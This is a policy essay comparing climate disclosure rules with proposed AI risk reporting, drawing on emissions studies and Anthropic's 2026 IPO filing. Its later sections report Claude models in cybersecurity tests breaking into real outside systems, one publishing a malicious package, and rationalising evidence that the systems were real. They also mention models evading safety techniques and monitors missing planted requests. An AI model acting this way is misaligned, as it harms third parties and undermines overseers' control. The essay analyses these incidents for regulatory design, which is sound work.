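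Among the French companies that filed, 96 per cent had a target for Scopes 1 and 2, but three-quarters of the plans for Scope 1 contained no numbers. Companies that planned larger cuts later made larger cuts, especially if their plans were quantified. But Bourveau and colleagues could check this only for the few companies that had filed at least twice. Half the companies ignored the regime, so those that filed repeatedly were probably the ones already committed to cutting emissions, and the result can't show that writing a plan caused the cuts.

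The most discouraging result comes from the EU's first sustainability reporting law, a 2014 directive that applied from 2017. It required large companies to report on the environment, their workers, human rights and corruption. *When climate reporting fails to create impact* (2024), a University of Auckland summary, describes a study by de Villiers and colleagues covering 2009 to 2020. The study found that European companies' social and environmental performance did not meaningfully improve after the directive, either in absolute terms or relative to American companies. De Villiers suggests that the directive had too little detailed guidance, no proper audit requirement and weak penalties.

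The British and EU results differ partly because the studies measured different things. A company can add up its tonnes of carbon dioxide, but "social and environmental performance" combines many subjects, and the average may hide a real improvement in one of them. The rules also differed, because Britain told companies which figure to publish and in which document, while the EU directive left them much more freedom. By the end of 2016, 98 per cent of the British companies that Jouvenot and Krueger tracked were complying. Before the British rule, Unilever and Tesco both published progress on emissions, but one gave the total reduction over several years and the other gave yearly percentages, so an investor could not tell which company emitted less.

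Only one of these studies concerns the TCFD's template. In 2018 CDP reorganised its questionnaire under the TCFD's four headings. Yoon (2026), in an article for ECGI, a European research network on corporate governance, describes a study of the change covering more than 14,000 companies in 91 countries. Companies that used the new format cut their Scope 1 emissions by 5.9 per cent in the first year and 7.7 per cent by the third, relative to similar companies that did not use it. Their suppliers' emissions also fell, by about 3.6 per cent, so the companies do not seem to have simply outsourced their most polluting work.

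These companies chose to answer CDP, and a company that plans to cut its emissions has more reason to answer. A 5.9 per cent cut is also a very fast response to a new questionnaire layout, since a factory may need years to replace its equipment. Some of the difference probably existed before 2018 in plans and budgets that the researchers could not observe.

### What investors did

Climate disclosure was supposed to work through investors. In *Does Climate Disclosure Work to Reduce Greenhouse Gas Emissions?*, Williams (2025) sets out the theory that investors with better data will price companies' carbon risk and move their money, making it more expensive for laggards to raise capital.

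Share prices barely moved on average when Britain announced its carbon disclosure rule. Florackis, Muktadir-Al-Mukit and colleagues (2025), in *Stock market reaction to mandatory carbon disclosure announcements*, examined five steps in the rule's adoption, beginning in 2011. The average abnormal return (the part of a share's movement that the wider market does not explain) was −0.24 per cent, too small to distinguish from chance. But companies with both high carbon intensity and high institutional ownership lost an average of about £9 million in market value, which would be just under 1 per cent for a company worth £1 billion. The losses were larger where the institutions were long-term investors or came from countries with strong climate norms.

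Share prices reacted more clearly once the figures came out. Jouvenot and Krueger found that, in the three days around each company's first report under the rule, shares in the companies with the highest emissions for their industry did about 2.5 per cent worse than shares in those with the lowest. Most investors could not have known at the announcement stage which companies would look worst, which may explain why the earlier reaction was so weak. Companies published the reports with their annual earnings, but the result held after the researchers allowed for earnings surprises. In the United States, where investors had to add up the figures site by site, Tomar (2022) found only ambiguous evidence that share prices responded.

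Some investors also changed their holdings. After the British rule, institutional investors' ownership of high-emission companies fell by about 4 percentage points relative to low-emission ones, and no such change occurred elsewhere in Europe. Yoon reports that ownership by distant, climate-focused funds rose by about 36 per cent at companies that used CDP's new format.

The largest shift followed a French law that, from January 2016, required insurers, pension funds and asset managers to report on their own exposure to climate risk. Mésonnier and Nguyen (2021), in *Showing off cleaner hands*, found that these investors cut their holdings of fossil-fuel companies' securities by about 40 per cent relative to investors the law did not cover. A fund manager who must publish the fund's coal holdings has a more direct reason to sell them than one who only learns what a coal company emits.

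None of this proves that polluters found it harder to raise money. When a pension fund sells its shares in an oil company, another investor buys them, and the company has the same amount of cash as before. The sale affects the company only if its share price stays lower or its lenders charge more. If disclosure adds 0.1 percentage points to the interest rate on a £500 million loan, the company pays an extra £500,000 a year. If cutting its emissions would cost £5 million a year, it will pay the extra interest instead.

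Witney cites research suggesting that companies do not closely track changes in their cost of capital or respond to small ones. Some research also links higher emissions to higher returns on assets. If that link lasts, investors who care only about profit may buy the shares that climate-minded funds sell. How much they buy depends largely on whether they expect governments to tax or restrict carbon. Investors can learn from disclosure which companies emit most, but a carbon price gives them a much stronger reason to care than disclosure alone.

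### Why companies cut emissions

Companies may also have responded to pressure from outside the stock market, or to something they learned. Witney concludes that the British evidence does not establish any single explanation. The American programme allows more precise tests, because companies began measuring their emissions two years before the public saw the results.

If managers cut emissions because measuring them revealed waste, the cuts should have begun in 2010, when most sites first recorded their emissions. Tomar found no significant response until the figures became public. But Tomar had to estimate most sites' earlier emissions from other data, which weakens the test, and managers may have found savings in 2010 that took two years to carry out. Tang and Demeritt's interviews in Britain suggest that companies in energy-intensive industries cut emissions because they saw a chance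 to save money, so measurement may have prompted cuts at some companies.

**Comparison with competitors.** Tomar has better evidence that disclosure led sites to cut emissions by letting them compare themselves with competitors. After publication, the spread of emissions among sites in the same industry narrowed by 20 to 31 per cent. That could happen without disclosure if the worst sites were catching up anyway, so Tomar used the delay in publication to check. The figures for 2010 came out in 2012, and sites that ranked badly in them made larger cuts in 2012. The figures for 2011 existed by then but were unpublished, and a site's rank in them did not help predict its 2012 cuts. Sites whose owners often looked up competitors' financial filings also cut more.

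The British results point the same way. Emissions became more alike within British industries, while Jouvenot and Krueger found no such change in the rest of Europe. Yoon's study found the largest cuts in competitive global industries. It also found that auditing a company's emissions made little difference to how much that company cut, but that companies cut more in industries where audits were common. Managers have more reason to worry about ranking below their competitors when they believe those competitors' figures.

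The evidence on shareholder pressure is mixed even within the American programme. Tomar found no strong sign of it across all industries. Yang and colleagues, who studied only power plants, found larger cuts at those owned by listed companies. NBER puts the reduction at 10 per cent for these plants, compared with 7 per cent for all reporting plants. But listed companies also attract more attention from journalists and campaigners, which may help explain the difference. After the British rule, climate's share of the controversies RepRisk recorded rose at high-emission companies relative to low-emission ones.

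American sites cut their emissions more if their state's senators had voted for action on climate change, and if their owners had donated to the campaigns of local members of Congress. Tomar takes this as a sign that companies worried about future regulation. Congress had created the programme partly to prepare for a price on carbon, so companies had reason to think that high reported emissions might later cost them money.

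Comparison with competitors is therefore the explanation with the most direct support, and fear of regulation has some. Both pressures would be weaker for AI at present. Competitors can't compare descriptions of AI oversight the way they can compare tonnes of emissions. Companies also have less to fear from an embarrassing report if a government promises never to regulate beyond disclosure.

### What the 8 per cent says about AI

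Britain adopted its rule two years before the Financial Stability Board set up the TCFD and four years before the TCFD published its recommendations. By then the gap that Downar and colleagues measured had largely closed. The rule required companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, which then fell. It did not require scenario analysis, and no study has shown that describing a risk under the TCFD's headings makes a company reduce it.

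The British regulations also required companies to describe their principal risks and give information on environmental matters. Downar and colleagues can't rule out that these narrative duties influenced companies, and there is no way to separate their effect from that of the emissions figure. Yoon's study comes closer to the TCFD's template, but it also measured emissions, which CDP had asked companies about for years. The study is evidence for asking every company the same questions in the same format, but it cannot show what would happen if the answers contained no numbers.

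Williams uses the British and American emissions studies to judge how much the TCFD, the ISSB and similar frameworks are likely to achieve, and concludes with "cautious optimism". That may be fair for the parts of those frameworks that require emissions figures. For the narrative parts, the EU's 2014 directive is a closer precedent, and it showed no improvement. The French reduction plans are another, and most of them were too vague to hold a company to. New Zealand's reports became fuller under its mandate, but the studies of them did not measure companies' emissions.

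Downar and colleagues draw on a survey by Hombach and Sellhorn to list conditions under which a reporting duty should change what companies do. The table applies these conditions to the British rule and to two kinds of AI report.

| Condition | British emissions figure | Narrative AI risk report | Count of precisely defined AI incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule is precise and someone enforces it | Yes | Hard to achieve | Possible |
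| Readers learn something, or find it more easily | Yes, more easily | Only if the report is specific | Yes |
| The information matters to the company's prospects | Yes, where carbon has a price | Sometimes | Yes, if incidents lead to lawsuits or lost customers |
| Managers can improve the result | Yes, by emitting less | Yes, but rewriting the text is cheaper | Yes, but they can also stop looking for incidents |

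Mining offers a better precedent for AI incident reports. The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made mining companies list safety citations and accidents in their annual reports, although a government website already held the same records. Downar and colleagues cite research by Christensen and others that found the mines became safer. A safety citation is much more like an AI incident than a tonne of carbon dioxide is, because it records a specific failure at a specific place. But government inspectors issued the citations, so a mine could not improve its record by failing to notice its own violations. The public would learn of most AI incidents only if the company chose to look for them.

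### A study that could test AI reporting

Comparable evidence for AI would need an outcome that a third party measures the same way before and after a disclosure rule takes effect, both for companies the rule covers and for companies it doesn't. The companies' own incident counts would not work, because they rise when monitoring improves. Counting the risks that companies mention would show only that they had written more.

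Customer-service chatbots would be a practical place to start, because researchers can test them without a company's permission. If a law made companies with more than 1,000 employees publish how often their chatbots mislead customers, researchers could compare 200 companies just above the threshold with 200 just below it. Every three months, they would ask each chatbot 100 questions whose answers appear in the company's terms, such as how long a customer has to return a faulty kettle. They would keep the questions secret and replace them regularly so that companies couldn't train a chatbot to pass.

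The comparison group matters even more here than it did for emissions, because AI systems improve quickly whatever the law requires. If the reporting companies' error rate falls from 10 to 7 per cent, the law's estimated effect in a before-and-after comparison is a 30 per cent reduction. If the other companies' rate falls from 10 to 8 per cent over the same period, the estimate using them as a comparison group is a 12.5 per cent reduction, since 7 is 12.5 per cent less than 8.

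The law could copy the American delay between reporting and publication. Researchers would test the chatbots for a year before any duty applied. For the next year, companies would measure their error rates and report them only to the regulator. After that, they would publish them. An improvement during the private year would suggest that companies had learned from their own numbers or were preparing for publication. If errors fell only after publication, pressure from competitors, customers or investors would be the more likely cause.

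The study would underestimate the law's effect if the law also led to improvements in the comparison group, which could happen when companies share a supplier. If a large bank complains to the developer of its chatbot and the developer fixes the model, smaller banks that use the same model benefit too. Researchers could record which model each company uses and measure something the company controls, such as how long it takes to correct an error after a customer reports it. They should test every chatbot a company runs, including those of exempt subsidiaries, in case it moves its worst system outside the law's scope, as the power companies did.

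If the change in error rates typically varied between companies by about 4 percentage points, a study with 200 companies in each group would have a margin of error of about 0.8 points on the difference between the groups, small enough to detect the 1-point difference in the example. With six companies in each group, the margin would be at least 4.5 points, too large to detect the same effect. Small group size is the main obstacle to studying frontier developers, since there are few of them and nearly all would fall under the same law.

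Researchers could instead compare risks within the same developer. Suppose a law requires developers to publish how often their models help with requests for malware but does not mention fraud. An outside team could test models on both before and after the law. If the models became safer on malware but not on fraud, publication probably made a difference, though developers might also have moved effort from fraud to malware. The team would have to report both results, because the malware result alone would not show whether models had become less safe on fraud.

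Catastrophes are so rare that even a decade without one would be little evidence that reporting had helped. A study of severe risks would have to measure safeguards instead, for example by planting dangerous requests and recording how many a developer's monitoring detects. That requires the developer's cooperation or a legal right of access. Researchers can reconstruct a factory's past emissions from its fuel bills, but they can't test a model that its developer has withdrawn, so they have to collect baseline results before the law takes effect.

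## Adapting annual reports to AI developers

Climate disclosure regimes rest on the assumptions that many companies report, that their risks change slowly, and that the facts are safe to publish. These assumptions all fit frontier AI developers poorly. There are only a few such developers, some were private until recently, and they can release several models between annual reports. Publishing some of what they know about those models would also help attackers.

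### Reaching private developers

Disclosure rules under securities law mostly reach companies that sell shares to the public. Saeri and colleagues drew their sample of listed companies in December 2025, when Anthropic was still private. Eleven months later, Anthropic began trading as a $1.5 trillion company, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026).

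Some climate rules covered private companies and others did not.

| Climate rule | Private companies covered? | What brings a company in |
|---|---|---|
| SEC climate rule | No | Registration with the SEC |
| British emissions rule (2013) | No | A stock market listing |
| New Zealand's mandate | Some financial institutions | A listing, or assets for banks, insurers and fund managers |
| CSRD | Yes | Employees and turnover |
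| French emissions rule (2012) | Yes | Number of employees |
| California's SB 253 and SB 261 | Yes | Revenue, and business in the state |
| US emissions reporting programme | Yes | Emissions at each site |

Nearly half of the unlisted companies in a study of the French rule never filed a report, and private AI developers might not either. Private companies have no public shareholders to notice a missing report, so a regulator has to check. That is much easier with ten AI developers than with 2,000 French companies.

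None of the tests in the table suits AI developers, because a small team can train a powerful model before it has much to sell. A better rule would cover any developer that meets at least one of several tests, such as a threshold for training compute, training spending, or results on a dangerous-capability evaluation. The duty to report should also begin before a model is released, since a developer may use it internally for months.

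Outsiders can learn a little about a private developer from other companies' reports. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) counted 999 securities filings that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026. But a listed company that invests in a developer, or buys from it, can report only its own side of the relationship, such as the size of its contract. It probably doesn't know how often the developer's monitoring fails.

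### What Anthropic told investors

A company that offers shares to the American public for the first time files a registration statement on Form S-1. Its main part, the prospectus, describes the business and its risks to possible buyers. The SEC does not vouch for the prospectus's accuracy. Anthropic submitted a draft to the SEC confidentially on 1 June 2026. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October, and trading began on 19 November. The sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Anthropic's first annual report, a separate filing, is due in 2027.

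Nearly a third of the 335-page filing is about risk, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. Companies going public commonly list a great many risks, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the length proves little. The content is more unusual. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes several warnings about safety:

- Anthropic's models write much of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work.
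- The models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".
- The whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Anthropic also told investors that its most capable models could meaningfully help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, and that its safeguards are incomplete, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

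These warnings partly address the worry that an investor test leaves out the gravest risks. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found nothing about dangerous capabilities in 50 annual filings. Anthropic's business depends on AI far more than most of those companies' do, so a catastrophe is easier to recognise as a financial risk. Its shareholders also have 30 times as much to lose as those of the $50 billion developer in the earlier example. But if an accident destroyed the company and did $10 trillion of harm in total, they would bear only 15 per cent of that harm.

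Critics found the filing too mild or aimed at the wrong readers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, objects that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary problem. In the filing's best-known sentence, Anthropic reports that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The sentence gives no probability, although Nolan notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic says little about the risks to people other than investors, and wants AI companies to publish a second kind of prospectus for the public.

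That complaint is stronger in Anthropic's case because it is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, but this duty does not change what securities rules require the company to report.

### What an annual report would have told investors, and when

In 2026 four Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.

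The timeline combines Anthropic's two public accounts, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and an assessment from September. It adds the annual reports Anthropic would have published if it had been listed throughout and had reported at the end of each March.

| Date | What happened | What the public knew about Anthropic's break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | Nothing |
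| End of March | *Annual report for 2025* | Nothing, because Anthropic did not know either |
| From April | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model broke into outside systems | Nothing |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform | Nothing |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searched its own test records, stopped its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents | Nothing |
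| 30 July | Anthropic published its first account | Three incidents, described as mainly an operational failure |
| August | Anthropic found the January incident | The same three |
| 9 September | Anthropic published its second account | Four incidents, with misaligned behaviour |
| End of March 2027 | *Annual report for 2026* | The first news for someone who reads only annual reports |

Anthropic published its first account six days after finding the incidents. Someone who relied on the annual report would have waited 250 days. The report would also have described outdated models, because Anthropic had released Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 by September.

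Most of the delay before July came from detection. Anthropic took at least six months to find the January incident, and the two victims it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions either. A reporting deadline cannot speed up disclosure of an incident nobody has found. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs and missed the January incident. It then scanned 481 million records and used Claude to review 9.2 million of them. An incident report should therefore state how much the developer searched and by what method, so that readers can judge whether a developer that reports no incidents searched thoroughly.

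British annual reports were also slow to mention AI risk. Jaworski and Sutton found that the share mentioning it rose from 9.8 per cent in 2023 to 30.4 per cent in 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but most reports published in 2023 covered financial years that ended in 2022. Companies wrote mostly about what might happen, and only seven of the 9,821 reports described a specific harm that AI had caused. The researchers checked by hand every passage their software flagged as a harm, but they could not measure how many it missed.

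### Reporting at each release or after each incident

A report published with each model release reaches customers when they are deciding whether to use the model. Anthropic and other developers already publish such reports, often called "system cards". In 2026, however, Anthropic's pre-release checks did not detect misalignment this severe, so a release report based on them would have been too reassuring. A report tied to public release would also have left out the internal research model, which was about as capable as Mythos 5.

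Release reports are better than annual reports at showing whether a known problem is getting smaller. In a simulated version of one break-in, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Customers can use that comparison, though Anthropic is unsure how far simulated results carry over to real systems. Developers should also have to update the report when they substantially change a model without renaming it.

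Event-driven reports would have disclosed the break-ins soonest, but Anthropic's early account of them was partly wrong. In July, it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. After more tests, it concluded in September that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It also admitted that it should not have based such strong claims on the models' own statements.

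A regulator could allow for this by asking for two reports. Within a few days, the developer would say what happened, when, to how many organisations, and whether it had stopped. Within about two months it would explain the cause and correct the first report. Anthropic's second account came 41 days after its first, so two months seems achievable.

The event that triggers a report matters as much as the deadline for filing it. In 2023 the SEC began requiring listed companies to report material cybersecurity incidents within four business days of judging them material. But a break-in that exposes a few hundred database records is unlikely to be financially material to a company worth $1.5 trillion, and the rule covers threats to a company's own systems and data, not attacks by its model on someone else. SB 53's 15-day deadline probably did not apply either, since its definition of a critical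 incident depends on injury, catastrophe or a model deceiving its developer. An AI rule should name the event directly, for example "a model gained access to an outside system without the owner's permission".

Annual reports would still be useful for listing the year's releases and incidents in one place, correcting earlier accounts, and covering matters that change slowly, such as board oversight, insurance and lawsuits.

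### Publishing without helping attackers

An AI developer's annual report could help attackers in a way that a factory's emissions figure would not. Suppose a developer's model finds an unknown flaw in software that hospitals use for patient records. In a separate test, the developer's monitoring misses 30 of 100 dangerous requests that the developer planted. Investors and hospitals have good reason to want both facts, but an attacker would want to know which software has the flaw and which requests got through.

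| Form of disclosure | What the public would see | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Everything, including the flaw and the 30 missed requests | Nothing in accountability, but attackers can use it |
| Redacted publication | The report, with the software's name and the missed requests blacked out | Readers can't tell whether a gap hides a danger or an embarrassment |
| Confidential filing with a public summary | A serious flaw in health software, and a 30 per cent miss rate | The public depends on the regulator to read the full report and object to a misleading summary |

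Full publication can also lead companies to write less, because the easiest way to keep a dangerous detail out of a public report is not to record it. For the most serious risks, confidential filing with a public summary is therefore the best of the three, provided someone outside the company checks the summary. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report shows why that check matters, because the withheld examples lowered the reviewers' opinion of the company's monitoring.

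Developers should never be allowed to withhold from the summary the date, the kind of system, the number of people or organisations affected, the severity, or whether the problem has been fixed. In this example, the developer should also have to disclose the 30 per cent figure. Publishing it would embarrass the developer but give an attacker little help without the details of the missed requests.

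Secrecy should also end when the danger does. Once the software maker has repaired a flaw in hospital software and hospitals have installed the update, the AI developer can publish the details, but a method for making a pathogen more infectious stays dangerous indefinitely. Securities law already sets a deadline for ending secrecy in one procedure. A company may submit drafts of its S-1 confidentially, but it must publish them at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors, as *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains. An AI regulator could similarly set a publication date for every confidential report and require a new reason for any extension.

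Anthropic combined these methods when it disclosed the break-ins. It published the record of the Mythos 5 incident, withheld the other records in July to protect the victims, and agreed to let METR see confidential material and interview staff. Anthropic chose these terms itself, but under a legal duty, a developer with something worse to hide would have to accept similar ones.

Once a developer's shares are publicly traded, confidential reports also create a risk of insider trading. The rules need to stop staff and officials from trading on a serious failure that investors do not know about, and the public summary needs to appear quickly.

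### Supervision instead of disclosure

The small number of developers also makes their reports easier to review. The CSRD reports in EFRAG's first study ran to about 75,000 pages. If the six companies that signed the White House accord each wrote as much as Anthropic did in its S-1, they would produce about 2,000 pages, which one analyst could read in two or three weeks. On this view, AI disclosure is easier than climate disclosure, and investors may not need to be involved, because a regulator can contact six companies directly.

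Bank supervision is a model for such direct oversight. A bank supervisor can demand documents, interview staff and order changes without waiting for shareholders to react. An AI supervisor could also read details that are too dangerous to publish. Employing ten specialists for each of six developers, at $500,000 per specialist, would cost $30 million a year, far less than the SEC's climate rule would have cost companies.

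Anthropic's ownership structure strengthens the case. A company that the founders own holds one special share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. A separate trust can generally choose most of the directors. Public shareholders who read about a danger can sell their shares, but they can't outvote the founders.

Still, the break-ins are evidence for making some of this information public. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin its search two days later. If OpenAI had told only a supervisor, Anthropic would have learned of the problem only if the supervisor had passed on a warning. This is a single case, but the search found incidents that neither Anthropic nor the victims it could reach had noticed.

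Confidential supervision can also fail without anyone outside knowing. American supervisors gave Silicon Valley Bank dozens of warnings that investors could not see, but did not make it fix the problems before it collapsed in March 2023. An AI supervisor might also fail to get problems fixed in time, and might lack the skills to judge the evidence. Government testing also carries risks. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

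A government may also have other disputes with the company it supervises. Anthropic is fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow some military uses of its models. A developer in that position could reasonably fear that officials would use a candid safety report against it. The supervisor would need legal independence and limits on what it can share with other agencies.

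For catastrophic risks at frontier developers, direct supervision would probably achieve more than disclosure to investors, because a supervisor can see the dangerous details and order a company to act on them. The supervisor should publish a short account of each serious incident, so that other developers can look for the same fault and outsiders can see whether the supervisor responded. Investors would still need reports on lawsuits, insurance, suppliers and the cost of losing a major model. Disclosure is also more practical than supervision for the thousands of banks, hospitals and retailers that use AI, since no supervisor could question each of them every year.
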